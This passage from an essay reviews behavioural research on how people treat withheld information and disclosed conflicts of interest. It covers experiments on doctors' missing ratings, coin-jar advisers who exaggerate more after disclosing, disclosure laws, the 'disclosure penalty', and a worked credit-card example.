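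Sah and Read point out that if real providers often leave out decent ratings too, people who do not assume the worst about a missing rating are not making a mistake. They also cite a 2016 study by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton, in which participants did assume the worst about people who chose not to answer sensitive questions, such as whether they had cheated on their taxes.

Comparing options seems to help more than reflection. In Sah and Read's fourth experiment, 117 students could move back and forth between four doctors' profiles. One doctor had a low trustworthiness rating and a strong conflict of interest. Students who saw these facts rated their likelihood of choosing that doctor at 45 out of 100, and students who saw "declined to disclose" instead rated it at 48. The averages did not differ reliably, but groups of about 30 are too small to show that they were the same.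 Sah and Read conclude that the students believed the hidden facts were the worst possible. That conclusion is too strong, because the hidden trustworthiness rating was 50 on a scale that went down to 30.

### Advisers who declare their interests

Governments often require professionals to disclose their conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that disclosure is the one thing very different conflict-of-interest policies have in common. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that disclosure can leave the people receiving advice worse off.

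Cain describes their experiment in detail in a doctoral dissertation. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. Other students saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and then guessed the jar's value, earning more the closer they came. Some advisers also earned more if that guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The table shows averages across six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

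| What advisers earned more for | Advice | Advice minus the adviser's own estimate | Listener's guess | Listener's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when a note told listeners how the advisers were paid. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

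Listeners who saw the disclosure discounted the advice more. Their guesses were $7.64 away from it on average, compared with $5.17 for listeners who did not know about the conflict. But the advice had risen by $4, so the extra discount of about $2.50 was too small to cancel the exaggeration.

The harm to listeners is less clear than it looks, because most people in the experiment underestimated the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the true average, but the guesses were more scattered, which made the error larger. Cain acknowledged this problem and ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated house prices from much better information. In that experiment, disclosure made listeners discount the advice significantly, and discounting tended to make their guesses more accurate. Advisers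 still exaggerated more when they had to disclose, and this result has held up better in later work than the effects on listeners' guesses.

*Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* describes an experiment in which deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common whether or not advisers disclosed their interests. Contrary to what moral licensing implies, advisers did not think deception was more acceptable after disclosing. They also did not expect the people they advised to react drastically to the disclosure.

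Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, respond that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain argues in his dissertation that professional bias is more often unintentional. If so, a patient may correctly judge that her doctor is honest and still discount the advice too little.

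Field evidence is mixed and mostly concerns how doctors and companies respond to disclosure laws. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic versions of several kinds of drug. A federal law that took effect in 2012 hardly changed average payments from drug companies to prescribers, but companies began paying more to fewer doctors.

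Listeners may also find it awkward to act on their doubts. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports three experiments with medical scenarios and one field experiment with real money. Disclosure lowered people's trust in advice but made them worry that rejecting it would signal distrust. A patient might therefore privately discount a doctor's advice and follow it anyway.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) report in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that showing listeners biased and unbiased advice at the same time helps when they discount biased advice too little. Like the comparison of doctors' profiles, this gives them an idea of how large the bias is, which disclosure alone does not.

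### Practice and feedback

Feedback did not reduce neglect in Enke's experiment, and it did not help in the coin-jar experiment either. In the last three of the six rounds, everyone learned each jar's true value after guessing. Listeners earned an average of $1.35 a round in those rounds, down from $1.64 in the first three, but the drop was not statistically reliable. Cain warns against concluding much from three rounds.

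Feedback can help people allow for missing evidence when silence has a simple meaning. Sah and Read describe a 1989 experiment by Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey in which people bid for assets whose sellers could reveal or hide the quality. Bidders did not at first assume the worst about sellers who hid it, but they did after several rounds, each of which gave them another example of what silence meant.

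Everyday experience often teaches people less about missing evidence. When film studios expect bad reviews, they sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that these films initially drew larger audiences than they would have with bad reviews. A filmgoer who sees one learns that it is bad, but may never find out that critics had not seen it, and so has no reason to connect its quality with the missing reviews.

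### Better judgement or general distrust?

A warning that makes people believe everything less will protect them from misleading messages, but it will also make them discount honest ones. To distinguish this general distrust from better judgement, an experiment has to include cases where there is nothing to correct. Walters and colleagues included topics on which people were not overconfident. Mantel and colleagues included such cases in a study of mood, and found that cheerful students were less interested in products only when the descriptions left out important information.

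Warnings about a source have worked less well. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, and others that it came from someone trying to make them answer too low. Other groups read that it was random, or that its source might have had such an aim. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

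When warnings do have an effect, they can also make people judge the source too harshly. The doctor who "refused" to provide a rating had done the same thing as the doctor who "did not provide" it, but people also rated the first doctor lower for competence, credibility and integrity, averaging 4.5 rather than 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, studied this problem directly in six experiments with 1,766 people. They use the term "disclosure penalty" for the damage to advisers who give good advice but still have to disclose a conflict of interest.

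Some of this penalty is reasonable, as the example of the two credit cards shows. Suppose half of all advisers care only about you and half care only about themselves, and you can't tell which kind you have met. If nobody earns a bonus, a recommended card is 62.5% likely to be good, whichever card it is. If you learn that all advisers earn a bonus when you take the first card, you can expect the selfish ones always to recommend it, so the first card is only 58% likely to be good when recommended. You are right to be warier, even though a caring adviser's recommendation is still right 75% of the time.

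But you should also trust an adviser more if they recommend the second card. Only a caring adviser would do that, so the card is 75% likely to be good. A listener who discounts all advice equally after the disclosure will miss this.
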